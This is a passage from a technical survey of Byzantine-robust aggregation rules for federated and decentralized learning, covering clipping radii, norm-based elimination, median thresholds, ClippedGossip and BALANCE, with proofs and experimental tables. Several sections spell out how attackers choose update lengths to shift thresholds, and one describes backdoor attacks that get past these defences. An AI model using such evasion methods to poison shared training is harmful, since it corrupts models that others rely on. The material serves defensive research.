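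The aggregation error must shrink with the spread of the honest gradients, and this matters most when a model is large enough to fit every worker's data. The honest gradients then all approach zero, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach an exact solution despite Byzantine workers if the heterogeneity and the Byzantine fraction δ are small enough. Their proof relies on the error shrinking in this way. Suppose δ = 0.1 and the server keeps the clipping radius of 1.58 that suited a spread of 1. If the spread later falls to 0.01, Byzantine workers can still move the average by 0.158, about 16 times the spread.

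Agnostic rules exist. Bucketing randomly divides the updates into groups of s, averages each group, and passes the averages to an existing rule. This cuts the squared pairwise spread by a factor of s, but can multiply the Byzantine share by up to s, since one bad update corrupts its group's average. With a suitable s, Krum satisfies the definition for δ below a quarter and the geometric median satisfies it for δ below a half. Neither uses ρₚ. In the uneven digit experiment without attackers described earlier, groups of two raised the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median from 80.4% to 95.6% and that of Krum from 89.9% to 93.3%.

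For centered clipping, Karimireddy and colleagues used a radius of τ = 10/(1 − β), where β is the momentum weight. The factor 1/(1 − β) accounts for the extra length of a momentum vector that sums past gradients instead of averaging them, but the 10 stays the same regardless of the gradient scale. They called a radius that adapts automatically "an important open question".

With that formula, centered clipping came close to ideal accuracy on digits sorted by label, with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25. It did so under five attacks, including label flipping, without tuning for each one. This is consistent with the failure of the limit of 2 in the other experiment, because the formula gives a radius of at least 10 on the scale used there, whichever way the code computes momentum. Allouah and colleagues also found that a larger limit suited sorted data, and the two experiments differed in the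 reference point and the rest of the aggregation. The result shows that a reasonable constant exists for this model and data set, but not how to find one for another. Karimireddy and colleagues themselves suggest the geometric median with bucketing and momentum when a proper radius is hard to find.

### Testing each update alone

The proof by Otsuka and colleagues in the previous section applies to more than clipping. It rules out every method that passes each update through the same fixed function and averages the results, because any such method other than the plain average can be wrong even when all workers agree. These methods include clipping to a fixed length, rejecting every update longer than a fixed limit, and using a fixed function that gradually reduces the weight of long vectors.

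The proof needs only one Byzantine worker, and it holds even when each update is a single number. A fixed rule has no information about where the honest updates lie, so it must treat a vector of length 10 the same way in every round, even though that vector may be an attack in one round and ordinary in another.

A fixed threshold lacks what Otsuka and colleagues call side information. For centered clipping, this consists of the reference point r and the radius τ, which help only while they fit the current round. For instance, their guarantee for the centered truncated mean assumes a known bound on the mean squared distance of honest updates from r, and this bound must not exceed a fixed multiple of ρₚ². If a server kept r and τ fixed throughout training, it would again be applying one function to every update, and the impossibility proof would apply.

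A server that cannot assume the gradient scale in advance must therefore estimate it from the other updates in the round, from a reference such as an update computed on trusted data, or from earlier rounds. The proof does not apply when updates are compared with one another, because the treatment of g₁ then depends on g₂ to gₙ. The other two sources provide side information, which is useful only to the extent that it matches the current honest gradients.

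### Later answers to the open question

Some later work on centered clipping still assumes a known gradient scale. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a robustness coefficient for a single pass, but computes the clipping radius from the honest updates' distances to their own average. The paper also assumes that the starting point is no further from that average than a typical honest update.

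*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* uses a version of centered clipping that resets the radius τ before every pass, so the server needs to know f but not the variance of the honest updates. The server measures the distance of each update from the current estimate v and sets τ to the 2f-th largest distance. It then clips as usual and moves v by the sum of the clipped differences divided by n − f.

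The choice of 2f balances the two errors from the previous section. At most f of the 2f furthest updates are Byzantine, so at least f are honest. Clipping takes τ off the distance of each of those honest updates, which offsets the most that f Byzantine workers can add, fτ in total. What remains is at most the sum of the distances of no more than 2f honest updates. From this it follows that each pass leaves a squared error of at most

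2f/(n − f) · (the previous squared error + the honest variance).

Repeated passes reduce the bound to 2f/(n − 3f) times the honest variance. For one Byzantine worker in ten, this factor is 0.286, about twice the theoretical minimum of 0.125.

Suppose nine honest workers send (4, 0), one Byzantine worker sends (−100, 0), and v starts at zero. The second-largest distance from v is 4, so τ = 4 and the first pass moves v to about (3.56, 0). Then τ drops to 0.44, and the second pass moves v to about (3.95, 0). A fixed limit of 2 measured from zero could not return a vector longer than 2.

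A small part of the starting error remains after any fixed number of passes, so the rule does not meet the strict definition of (f, κ)-robustness, which requires it to return the shared value exactly when all honest updates are identical. In this example, the error shrinks ninefold with each pass, so it hardly matters. Requiring f to be less than n/3 is a more serious restriction, since other rules have guarantees for f up to n/2. An accurate upper limit on f also matters more, because f now sets the radius.

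Other researchers have removed the need for a known variance without using clipping. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) notes that, within the class of rules with the strongest guarantees, the most efficient ones assume the defender can somehow compute the variance of the clean updates. It proposes a rule in that class that does not compute this variance explicitly, and its running time is roughly proportional to the number of workers times the number of parameters. In the paper's experiments, the rule remained effective with 20% of the updates corrupted.

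## Can the threshold be computed from the submitted gradients?

A server that does not know the gradient scale can still rank the gradients it receives by length. If every gradient becomes 25 times longer, so do the fourth-longest and the median, so a radius based on either scales with the gradients. But attackers supply some of the gradients being ranked. The rules below differ mainly in how far attackers can move the radius and in which honest updates are penalized as a result.

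### Adaptive robust clipping

Allouah and colleagues propose adaptive robust clipping (ARC) as a replacement for a fixed clipping length. It is a preliminary step, and a robust rule such as the trimmed mean still does the combining. The server sorts the n gradients by length, computes

k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and clips the k longest gradients to the length of the next one. With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, the formula gives 3.2, so the server cuts the three longest gradients to the length of the fourth. The clipped share is about 18% of the workers at δ = 0.1 and 32% at δ = 0.2, and it never exceeds half.

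The value of k has to be large enough that attackers cannot set the radius alone. Before rounding down, k equals f + f(1 − 2f/n), which is more than f whenever f is positive and below n/2, so the rounded value is at least f. The k longest gradients and the one that sets the radius therefore make at least f + 1 gradients that are at least as long as the radius. At most f of them are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and the radius cannot exceed the length of the longest honest gradient.

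But k must also be small enough to leave some honest gradients alone. As the previous section explained, clipping adds to κ at most the ratio of shortened to unchanged honest gradients, provided at least one is unchanged. ARC shortens at most k of the n − f honest gradients, which makes that ratio at most 2f/(n − 2f). If the second rule is (f, κ)-robust, the combination is therefore (f, κ′)-robust with

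κ′ = κ + 2f/(n − 2f).

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), so ARC at most triples a rule's κ. Clipping to a fixed length leaves the rule with no finite κ.

Both arguments also hold for a smaller k. If the server clipped only the f longest gradients, the radius would still be at most the longest honest length, and κ would rise by at most f/(n − 2f), which is half the bound for ARC's k. Gupta and Vaidya's norm-cap filter clips gradients in the same way, but then sums them without a second robust rule. The case for ARC's tighter radius therefore has to come from experiments, and Allouah and colleagues do not report a comparison with k = f.

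The ARC paper's claim that adding ARC has "no downside" is too strong for the worst case. Take ten workers, two of them Byzantine, and a second rule with the smallest possible κ, 1/3. ARC may shorten three honest gradients and leave five unchanged, which raises the guaranteed κ to 0.93. With B = 1, the convergence bound κG²/(1 − κB²) from the previous section grows from 0.5G² to 14G².

The second rule is still necessary, because ARC measures length from zero and so leaves a reversed gradient of ordinary length unchanged.

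### Results with ARC

Gains in the experiments were much larger than the guarantee suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained small image classifiers with ten honest workers on handwritten digits and with sixteen on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In every run the server averaged each gradient with its nearest neighbours and then applied a robust rule, with or without ARC in front. As in their test of fixed limits, the score is the best accuracy reached during training under the most damaging of five attacks.

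On digits sorted by label, the trimmed mean and the geometric median reached only about 15% accuracy without clipping, even with a single attacker. With ARC, both exceeded 85% against one or two attackers, and the trimmed mean came close to 70% against three. With a less extreme split and one attacker, ARC raised accuracy from below 65% to just under 98%. When the data was mildly uneven, ARC made no visible difference with up to three attackers, but with seven attackers among 17 workers it raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80%. The 75% figure in the previous section also came from using ARC.

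The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for one attacker among 17 workers. Plain averaging with no attacker reached 76.5% on the uneven split and 70% on the very uneven one.

| Second rule | Uneven data, no clipping | Uneven data, ARC | Very uneven data, no clipping | Very uneven data, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
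| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| MultiKrum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |

The choice of the second rule hardly matters when ARC is applied first, but without ARC the best and worst rules differ by 27 points on very uneven data.

ARC helps a lot even though it weakens the worst-case guarantee. Allouah and colleagues begin their explanation with the limit on the radius. After ARC, the aggregate is never longer than the longest honest gradient, provided that the second rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input. The server can enforce this condition by clipping the output. Robust rules alone do not guarantee this bound on the aggregate. Suppose two honest workers send (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a Byzantine worker sends (1, 1). The coordinate-wise median returns (1, 1), which has length 1.41, although both honest gradients have length 1. ARC first shortens the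 third vector to (0.71, 0.71), and the median then returns that vector, which has length 1.

One step therefore moves the model by at most η times the length of the longest honest gradient. If honest gradients change at a rate of at most μ as the model moves, the maximum length grows by a factor of at most 1 + ημ per round. Over T rounds, it stays at or below M, which is its starting value times e^(ημT). If the step size η is proportional to 1/T, M does not depend on T, and the final squared gradient norm is at most about 5κ(G² + B²M²). This bound is finite for every Byzantine fraction below one half, whereas the general breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²). The two results are compatible because the general one allows arbitrarily large gradients at the starting model.

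The theorem falls well short of explaining the experiments quantitatively. It guarantees an improvement on the general lower bound only when f/n is extremely close to the breakdown point. With B = 1, its constants require f/n to be within 0.04% of one third. Because f and n are whole numbers, that requires at least about 2,560 workers, and the experiments had between 11 and 19. M also grows exponentially with the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss.

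The mechanism has some support from an experiment in which Allouah and colleagues multiplied the usual initial parameters by factors from 1 to 5. On sorted digits with one attacker, ARC raised accuracy by about 70 percentage points at factor 1, and this advantage had shrunk noticeably by factor 4. At factor 5, accuracy was about 10% with or without ARC, but training also failed without any attacker, so that result is weak evidence about clipping.

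ARC also adds little computation. The server has to compute every norm even with a fixed limit, so ARC's only extra step is sorting the n norms, which takes the same time however many parameters the model has.

### Dropping the longest gradients

The server can also discard the longest gradients. Gupta, Liu and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning*, drop the f longest gradients in each round and add up the remaining n − f. Gupta and Vaidya had used the same norm filter for regression, and the 2020 paper applies it to noisy mini-batch gradients.

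Their guarantee assumes that all honest workers draw data from the same distribution and that the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction. If f/n is below 1/(2 + μ/γ), the same formula as for regression, training approaches the solution up to an error caused by mini-batch noise. The limit falls to one twelfth when μ is ten times γ. The bound on the remaining error grows without limit as the step size shrinks, because part of the noise term does not depend on the step size. In ordinary training smaller steps reduce the noise, so this is probably a weakness of the proof.

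Gupta and colleagues tested elimination on handwritten digits with 40 workers, 8 of them faulty. The faulty workers either reversed their gradients or computed them from wrong labels. Elimination did about as well as the geometric median, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum. It was also faster, taking 0.57 seconds per training step, compared with 0.90 for the trimmed mean, 2.2 for MultiKrum and 2.5 for the geometric median.

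This was a mild test because the reversed gradients had their normal length. If 32 workers send g and 8 send −g, the plain average is 0.6g, which still points in the right direction and leaves little for a norm filter to correct.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues, in *Robust Distributed Learning Against Both Distributional Shifts and Byzantine Attacks*, study the same operation under the name norm-based screening. The server drops a fraction β of the gradients, the longest ones, and averages the rest. Their bound needs no assumption about how honest gradients are distributed. If β is at least the Byzantine fraction δ, the aggregate R satisfies

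‖R − ∇L‖ ≤ (2δ/(1 − β))‖∇L‖ + D,

where ∇L is the true gradient and D is the largest distance from an honest gradient to ∇L.

Because β ≥ δ, the server can keep a Byzantine vector only if it drops at least one honest gradient whose norm is at least as large. The Byzantine vector therefore has norm at most ‖∇L‖ + D and is within 2‖∇L‖ + D of the true gradient. Byzantine vectors make up at most δ/(1 − β) of the average, and every honest vector is within D of the true gradient. Adding up the weighted distances gives the bound.

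The aggregate is useful when the true gradient is large only if the factor 2δ/(1 − β) is below 1. Since β must be at least δ, this requires δ < 1/3. Zhou and colleagues present this as a correction to earlier work on norm screening, which had put the breakdown point at one half.

An upper bound on the error does not prove that the method fails beyond the limit, so the paper adds a counterexample with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. All four attackers send the exact reverse of the second-shortest honest gradient. The server drops the four longest gradients, which are all honest, and averages the two remaining honest gradients with the four reversed ones, so the model moves the wrong way.

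A simplified case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the honest gradients are all almost equal to g and the attackers send −g, made very slightly shorter. The server drops the f longest gradients, which are all honest, and keeps every attacker's gradient, so the average is (n − 3f)/(n − f) times g. For ten workers that is 0.78g with one attacker, 0.5g with two, 0.14g with three and −0.33g with four. With nine workers and three attackers it is zero. If the server instead clipped the f longest gradients and averaged all n, the result would be (n − 2f)/n times g, which stays positive as long as fewer than half the workers are attackers. Gupta and Vaidya found the same limits in their ideal case, one third for dropping and one half for shrinking.

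Screening does best against attackers who send long vectors. Zhou and colleagues trained a spam filter with 20 workers, 6 of them Byzantine, on randomly split data. Screening beat Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean when the attackers sent reversed gradients at double length or at 50 times the honest average. It had no clear advantage when the attackers sent vectors of ordinary length, and plain averaging also did well against those attacks.

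### Multiples of the median

ARC and elimination use f to decide how many gradients to treat as too long. A radius of θ times the median norm does not depend on f and may leave every gradient unchanged.

Attackers can still move the median. If they all send very long vectors, the median falls at the honest quantile ½/(1 − δ), and if they all send very short ones, it falls at (½ − δ)/(1 − δ). With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, attackers can therefore place the median anywhere between roughly the 38th and 63rd percentiles of the honest norms, and with two fifths, between the 17th and 83rd. The effect on the radius depends on how widely the honest norms vary. If the honest norms are all within 10% of one another, the attackers can barely change it.

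The argument for ARC's guarantee extends to this rule when θ is at least 1. At most half the gradients can be longer than the median, so clipping shortens at most n/2 honest gradients and leaves at least n/2 − f unchanged. Clipping before an (f, κ)-robust rule therefore increases κ by at most n/(n − 2f). For ten workers, two of them attackers, this bound is 1.67, compared with 0.67 for ARC. The bound is pessimistic for θ = 2, because the worst case requires half the workers to send gradients more than twice as long as the median.

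A high θ lets attackers do more damage. Suppose eight honest workers each send the same gradient g, of length 1, and the server averages their gradients with those of two attackers. If the attackers send −g, the average is 0.6g. With θ = 2 they can send −2g, which reduces it to 0.4g.

A radius can also depend on how much the norms vary. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the norms from their median. A common limit is the median plus three MADs, which loosens as the norms spread out. If the norms follow a normal distribution, three MADs are about two standard deviations, so the test rejects about 2% of honest updates even when there is no attacker.

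Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting*, apply this limit to changes in model output rather than to norms, in a network without a server. Each worker runs the models it receives on a few private examples and scores each model by its largest change in output from the worker's own previous model. The worker discards every model whose score exceeds the median score plus three MADs, and it skips the test if it has fewer than four models to compare.

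They prove that the test separates honest from Byzantine models perfectly if the Byzantine ones are a minority, every honest score is at or below the limit, and every Byzantine score is above it. These conditions nearly assume the conclusion, so the proposition is mostly useful as a list of what a designer would have to check. In simulations with 15 workers, the whole system caught about 96% of invalid models and rejected about 0.35% of honest ones. Those figures are for several tests combined, so they don't measure the effect of the MAD limit alone.

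Taherpour and Wang set their thresholds for the distance between models at the mean plus or minus three standard deviations, computing both statistics from the models that passed in the previous round. Computing them from the current round would be a mistake in a small group, because attackers who submit huge values inflate the standard deviation as well as the mean, and among ten numbers none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

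### Ten workers and two attackers

Suppose eight honest workers send gradients of length 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 3.0. Two attackers both send gradients of length 50, then 1.4, then 0. The server knows that f = 2. The table shows what happens to the honest gradients.

| Attackers' length | ARC | Elimination | Clip at twice the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | τ = 1.4; shortens 3.0 | drops no honest gradient | τ = 2.3; shortens 3.0 |
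| 1.4 | τ = 1.4; shortens 3.0 | drops 3.0 and one of the three at 1.4 | τ = 2.3; shortens 3.0 |
| 0 | τ = 1.1; shortens 3.0, 1.4 and 1.2 | drops 3.0 and 1.4 | τ = 2.0; shortens 3.0 |

When the two attackers send vectors of length 50, elimination removes both and keeps all eight honest gradients. With the other two methods, the attackers still contribute vectors of length 1.4 after ARC and 2.3 after clipping at twice the median length.

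When the attackers send vectors of length 1.4, three gradients tie for second longest, and elimination may drop either the honest one or one of the attackers'. Sending 1.39 instead ensures that both dropped gradients are honest. Neither clipping rule changes the attackers' vectors in this row, so any defence has to come from the rule that combines the gradients afterwards.

Although vectors of length 0 do not change the model directly, they take up the lowest places in the ranking and so move honest gradients into the group that the server treats as too long. Elimination then removes 4.4 of the total honest length of 10.4, ARC removes 2.3, and clipping at twice the median removes 1.0.

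In eight of the nine cells, the server reduces the contribution of the worker that sends 3.0. If that worker's gradient is long because its data is unusual, the server is reducing its only source of information about that data.

The median plus three MADs gives a limit of 1.9 against the first two attacks and 1.6 against the third, so only the gradient of length 3.0 exceeds it. The attackers can do better by sending vectors of length 1.0, close to the middle of the honest range. This lowers the MAD to 0.1 and the limit to 1.3, so the server also rejects the honest gradient of length 1.4. Adding a lower limit at the median minus three MADs would let the server reject the vectors of length 0 too, which none of the three rules in the table can do.

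### The nearest neighbours

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* gives a rule for networks without a server. Each worker measures the distances from its own model to its neighbours' models and computes its clipping radius from the smallest ones.

Each worker i gives worker j a weight Wᵢⱼ in its average, and the weights sum to 1, including the weight it gives itself. Let δₘₐₓ be the largest total weight that Byzantine neighbours hold in any honest worker's average. Worker i takes the closest workers, up to a total weight of 1 − δₘₐₓ, and sets

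τᵢ = √(Σ Wᵢⱼ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²),

where the sum runs over those workers and wᵢ is worker i's model.

The honest workers, including i itself, hold at least 1 − δₘₐₓ of the weight. The closest workers that together hold that much weight cannot have a larger weighted sum of squared distances than the honest ones, so distant attackers cannot push the radius above ρ, the honest spread around worker i's own model.

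The adaptive radius can be much smaller than ρ/(2√δ), the best radius in the simple derivation earlier. The adaptive radius is at most ρ, while the earlier one is 1.6ρ at δ = 0.1 and 5ρ at δ = 0.01.

The rule clips far more than the others when the ten lengths above are treated as distances from a worker that gives itself and each of its ten neighbours a weight of 1/11. With δₘₐₓ = 2/11, the worker uses itself and its eight nearest neighbours to compute the radius. If the attackers are at distance 50, the radius is 1.25 and two honest models lie outside it. If they are at distance 1.4, the radius is 0.95 and six honest models lie outside it. If they send back copies of the worker's own model, the radius falls to 0.74 and the worker clips all eight honest models. Each clipped model still pulls in its original direction, so the main drawback is slower mixing between workers.

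The paper tests the rule in a network of two groups of five honest workers joined by a single link, with one Byzantine worker in each group. The adaptive radius performed well under three attacks. However, fixed radii of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 all gave similar accuracy, so the experiment shows that the adaptive rule does no harm in this network, but not whether it is needed.

### Guessing f wrongly

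In practice, the server assumes a value for f. The next table shows what ARC and elimination do when two attackers send vectors of length 50 but the server assumes a different number of attackers.

| Assumed f | ARC | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | τ = 50; shortens nothing | keeps one vector of length 50 |
| 2 | τ = 1.4; shortens 3.0 | drops no honest gradient |
| 3 | τ = 1.2; shortens 3.0 and 1.4 | drops 3.0 |
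| 4 | τ = 1.2; shortens 3.0 and 1.4 | drops 3.0 and 1.4 |

Underestimating the number of gradients to drop is much worse than overestimating it. If the server drops only one, the remaining long vector contributes a vector of length 50/9, or about 5.6, to the average, while most of the gradients have length close to 1.

ARC's radius can tolerate more than f attackers because k is usually larger than f. With 100 workers and an assumed f of 10, k is 18, so the radius stays within the range of honest norms with up to 18 attackers, but 19 can raise it without limit. The second rule is also set for f = 10, however, so its guarantee no longer holds with 11 or more attackers.

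Overestimating the number of attackers does ARC relatively little harm, since ARC never shortens more than half of the gradients. With elimination, the harm depends on what the attackers send. If the server assumes four attackers but there are only two, who send short vectors, the server drops four honest gradients, and the attackers make up a third of the average instead of a fifth. The bound from Zhou and colleagues allows the server to drop any fraction β between δ and 1 − 2δ. That range runs from 10% to 80% at δ = 0.1 but only from 30% to 40% at δ = 0.3, which leaves less room for error.

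A low guess affects ClippedGossip's radius much as it affects ARC. If the worker in the example assumes δₘₐₓ = 1/11, its ten closest workers include one attacker at distance 50, and the radius rises from 1.25 to 15.

The median norm stays within the range of honest norms as long as a majority of workers are honest. If the server uses it with plain averaging, there is no f to set, but θ must take the place of f, and no formula links θ to the number of attackers. With ten workers, four attackers who send gradients of norm 50 leave the median within the honest range. A fifth attacker removes this protection, because the median becomes the midpoint between the largest honest norm and 50, and a radius of twice that midpoint accepts every attacker's gradient.

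## Can a worker use its own model as the yardstick?

Attackers can shift any threshold computed from the submitted gradients because they supply some of those gradients. In a network without a server, each worker has a model it has just trained on its own data. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* proposes BALANCE, a rule that measures distances from this model and scales its threshold by the model's norm. ClippedGossip also measures distances from the worker's own model, but it scales its threshold by the neighbours' distances.

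### Training without a server

Each worker i keeps its own model wᵢ and exchanges models with a set of neighbours. In every round it trains wᵢ on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours and receives theirs. It then decides which of the received models to accept and sets

wᵢ ← αwᵢ + (1 − α) · (average of the accepted models).

The self-weight α is the share the worker keeps for its own model. Repeated averaging pulls the honest models together, and information from a distant worker arrives after several rounds.

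No worker in a decentralized network sees all the models. A malicious worker can send different models to different neighbours, and an honest worker's neighbours can all be malicious even when few workers in the network are. In a ring, for example, both of an honest worker's neighbours may be malicious even though only a fifth of the network is. A rule that depends on f would need a separate f for each worker. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) reports that two such rules did worse than BALANCE and attributes the gap to their need for an exact count of Byzantine neighbours.

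### The BALANCE rule

A worker using BALANCE accepts a neighbour's model wⱼ if

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ θ₀ · e^(−at/T) · ‖wᵢ‖,

where t is the current round and T is the total number of rounds. The relative threshold starts at θ₀, and a sets how fast it shrinks. The reason for shrinking it is that honest models get closer together as training converges. With the values used in the paper, θ₀ = 0.3 and a = 1, the radius falls from 30% of the model's norm to 11%.

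Suppose a worker's model is (10, 0) and its first radius is 3. It accepts a neighbour's model of (8, 1), which is 2.2 away. It rejects (14, 0), which has the same direction but is 4 away, and (8, 6), which has the same norm but is 6.3 away. By the last round the radius is 1.1, and the worker would reject (8, 1) too. An accepted model of equal norm can differ in direction by at most 17 degrees in the first round and 6 degrees in the last.

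This rule works without knowing the gradients' units, because rescaling the loss and adjusting the step size to match leaves the models, and therefore the radius, unchanged.

A model's norm measures its size, which may have little to do with how much honest workers disagree. Suppose the workers fine-tune a pre-trained model of norm 100, and the honest versions never differ by more than 1. With θ₀ = 0.3, the first radius is 30, so a malicious model can be thirty times as far away as any honest one and still pass. The radius can also be too small when workers start from independent random models. Two such models of equal norm are almost perpendicular, so the distance between them is about 1.41 times their norm, and a worker with θ₀ = 0.3 would reject all its neighbours.

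BALANCE divides by the number of accepted models, so it has the drawback described earlier for rejection rules. With ten neighbours, two of them malicious, and α = 0.5, the attackers hold 10% of the weight if the worker accepts everyone. If it accepts the attackers and rejects all eight honest neighbours, they hold 50%, which is the most the self-weight allows.

### Two convergence theorems

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* proves one theorem for strongly convex losses and another for general ones. As before, γ is the least curvature of the loss L, μ is the fastest rate at which its gradient can change, and σ² is the mini-batch noise. The theorems also assume that every honest worker's model has norm at most ψ and that the gradient at that model has norm at most M.

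In the strongly convex case, after T rounds the expected gap between an honest worker's loss and the lowest possible loss is at most

(1 − γη)ᵀ · (initial gap) + 2μησ²/γ + 2θ₀Mψ(1 − α)/(γη).

The first term vanishes over time, the second is ordinary mini-batch noise, and the third is an error floor caused by accepting other workers' models.

To see whether this floor is informative, one can compare it with what the assumptions already imply. For a strongly convex loss, the gap is never more than the squared gradient norm divided by 2γ, so it is at most M²/(2γ) even for a model that has had no training. The floor is smaller than that only if

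θ₀ψ < ηM/(4(1 − α)).

The left-hand side is the largest possible acceptance radius. With α = 0.5, the right-hand side is ηM/2, half the length of the longest possible training step. At θ₀ = 0.3, the condition requires ηM to exceed 0.6ψ, so a single step could move the model by more than 60% of its maximum norm. For the handwritten-digit experiment, where η = 0.0003, the largest gradient norm would have to be more than 2,000 times the largest model norm.

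The paper's synthetic regression task has a strongly convex loss, so it allows a direct calculation. The true solution has 100 coefficients with standard deviation 5, so its norm is about 50. If the model starts at zero and the loss is the squared error, the first gradient has length about 100 and γ is 2. With η = 0.0006, the floor is about 1,250,000, while the untrained model's gap is about 2,500.

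The theorem for general losses bounds the average squared gradient norm over the run by

2 · (initial gap)/(ηT) + 4μησ² + 4θ₀Mψ(1 − α)/η.

Here the trivial bound is M², and comparing it with the last term gives the same condition on θ₀ψ. The theorems only require θ₀ψ to be at most M/(μ(1 − α)). Because they also require η ≤ 1/(4μ), the largest radius they allow is at least 16 times the largest one for which the floor is informative.

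The floor is so high because the proof counts every accepted neighbour, honest or not, as an error of up to the full radius. It also uses θ₀ throughout, even though the threshold shrinks. Even with the final threshold of 0.11, the step would have to be 22% of the maximum model norm.

The number of malicious workers doesn't appear in either bound, and the floor disappears when α = 1, so the guarantee is best for a worker that ignores everyone else. This makes sense because the theorems assume that each worker's gradients are unbiased estimates of the gradient of the common loss, so a worker could reach the solution alone. The theorems don't show that collaboration helps, although that is the reason for accepting other workers' models.

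The theorems also assume that the model norm is bounded by ψ, which may not hold. At θ₀ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, malicious neighbours can lengthen a worker's model by up to 15% in an early round, and a longer model has a larger radius in the next one. Training may pull the model back, but the theorems don't prove that it does.

None of this shows that BALANCE fails. It does mean that the case for the rule rests on experiments.

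### Experiments with BALANCE

In the main experiment of *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, 20 workers, four of them malicious, trained a small classifier on handwritten digits for 2,000 rounds. Each worker had ten neighbours, and about 80% of its images showed the same digit. The table gives the test error of the worst honest worker under three of the seven attacks. In the noise attack, malicious workers send random vectors. The trim attack is meant to push the combined model as far as possible from where it would otherwise go. The adaptive attacker knows the BALANCE rule and every honest model, and makes small changes to those models.

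| Rule | No attack | Noise | Trim attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| BALANCE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Workers that trained alone had an error of 0.29, so BALANCE preserved most of the benefit of collaboration. The noise column is an easy test because almost any radius would exclude the random vectors, whose norms are in the thousands.

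Results on three other real data sets were similar. The worst error under attack was 0.17 on clothing images (0.16 without an attack), 0.05 on smartphone motion data (0.04 without) and 0.13 on photographs of faces (0.10 without). When each worker held only three of the ten digits, the error rose from 0.10 to at most 0.14.

The paper also varied θ₀ and a, and the error became large when either was too large. A large θ₀ leads workers to accept malicious models, while a large a shrinks the radius so fast that they reject honest ones. At a = 5, for instance, the final radius would be only 0.2% of the model's norm.

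Keeping the threshold at 0.3 throughout raised the error under the adaptive attack from 0.11 to 0.14 and changed it by at most 0.01 under the other attacks. Another variant used the neighbours' median distance as the radius whenever that distance was below 30% of the model's norm. This raised the error under the trim attack to 0.18, because a worker that uses the median rejects about half its neighbours even when all of them are honest.

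Two of the results are hard to reconcile with the described set-up. The error stayed at 0.10 or 0.11 when workers started from different models. Independent random starts would have been too far apart for any worker to accept another's model, so the starting models were presumably closer together. On the synthetic regression task, BALANCE's mean squared error was 0.36, but the noise in the data has variance 1, so even a perfect model should have an error of about 1. Either the data or the error measure must have differed from the description.

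### Tests by other researchers

Later tests were less favourable. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested thirteen defences against backdoor attacks, which train a model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger. In the original BALANCE experiments, such attacks succeeded on at most 2% of triggered inputs, but the attackers had multiplied their models by the number of workers, which made the models easy to detect.

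Bouchiha and colleagues used subtler attacks. Three of the 20 workers were malicious, each worker had ten neighbours, and the workers started from different models. The attacks on BALANCE succeeded 52% of the time on the worst-affected honest worker, averaged over three attacks, two image data sets, and even and uneven data splits. The strongest attack succeeded on 73% of triggered CIFAR-10 photographs with an even split and 86% with an uneven one. The same attack also succeeded at least two thirds of the time against every other defence tested on those photographs.

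Another version of BALANCE uses a different scale. Its radius starts from the median distance of the received models plus one median absolute deviation, and never rises above its previous value. Average attack success fell to 35%. Almost all of the improvement was on traffic signs, where success fell from 42% to 12%, compared with 61% to 57% on CIFAR-10. So measuring how far apart the models are can work better than measuring how large they are, at least on some data. However, a radius that becomes too small in one round can never recover.

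*Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) compares BALANCE with its own system on ten workers with five neighbours each, at most one of them malicious. The table shows the accuracy of BALANCE on clothing images, in per cent, against attackers that trained on wrong labels.

| Data and attack | Average worker | Worst worker | Best worker |
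|---|---|---|---|
| Even data, no attack | 86 | 81 | 89 |
| Even data, attack | 82 | 75 | 87 |
| Very uneven data, no attack | 63 | 47 | 74 |
| Very uneven data, attack | 55 | 35 | 69 |

Uneven data lowered the average worker's score by 23 points with no attacker present, while the attack lowered it by 4 points on even data and 8 on uneven data. The worst worker lost more in every comparison. Under BALANCE, a worker learns only from its own data and the neighbours it accepts, so an unusual worker can end up with a much poorer model than the rest. The competing system, in which all workers agree on one set of updates and share one model, reached 68% in the last row.

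Li and colleagues wrote their own implementation of BALANCE. So did Bouchiha and colleagues, who note that no public implementation existed. Some of the difference from the original results may therefore come from the code or the training settings.

### Adding heterogeneity and the network

*Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more informative analysis as part of SketchGuard, a system that applies BALANCE's test to compressed models first. The analysis starts with displacement, the distance that accepted models can move a worker in one round. As with the earlier bound δτ, malicious models within the radius move the worker by at most bτ, where b is their total weight in the worker's average.

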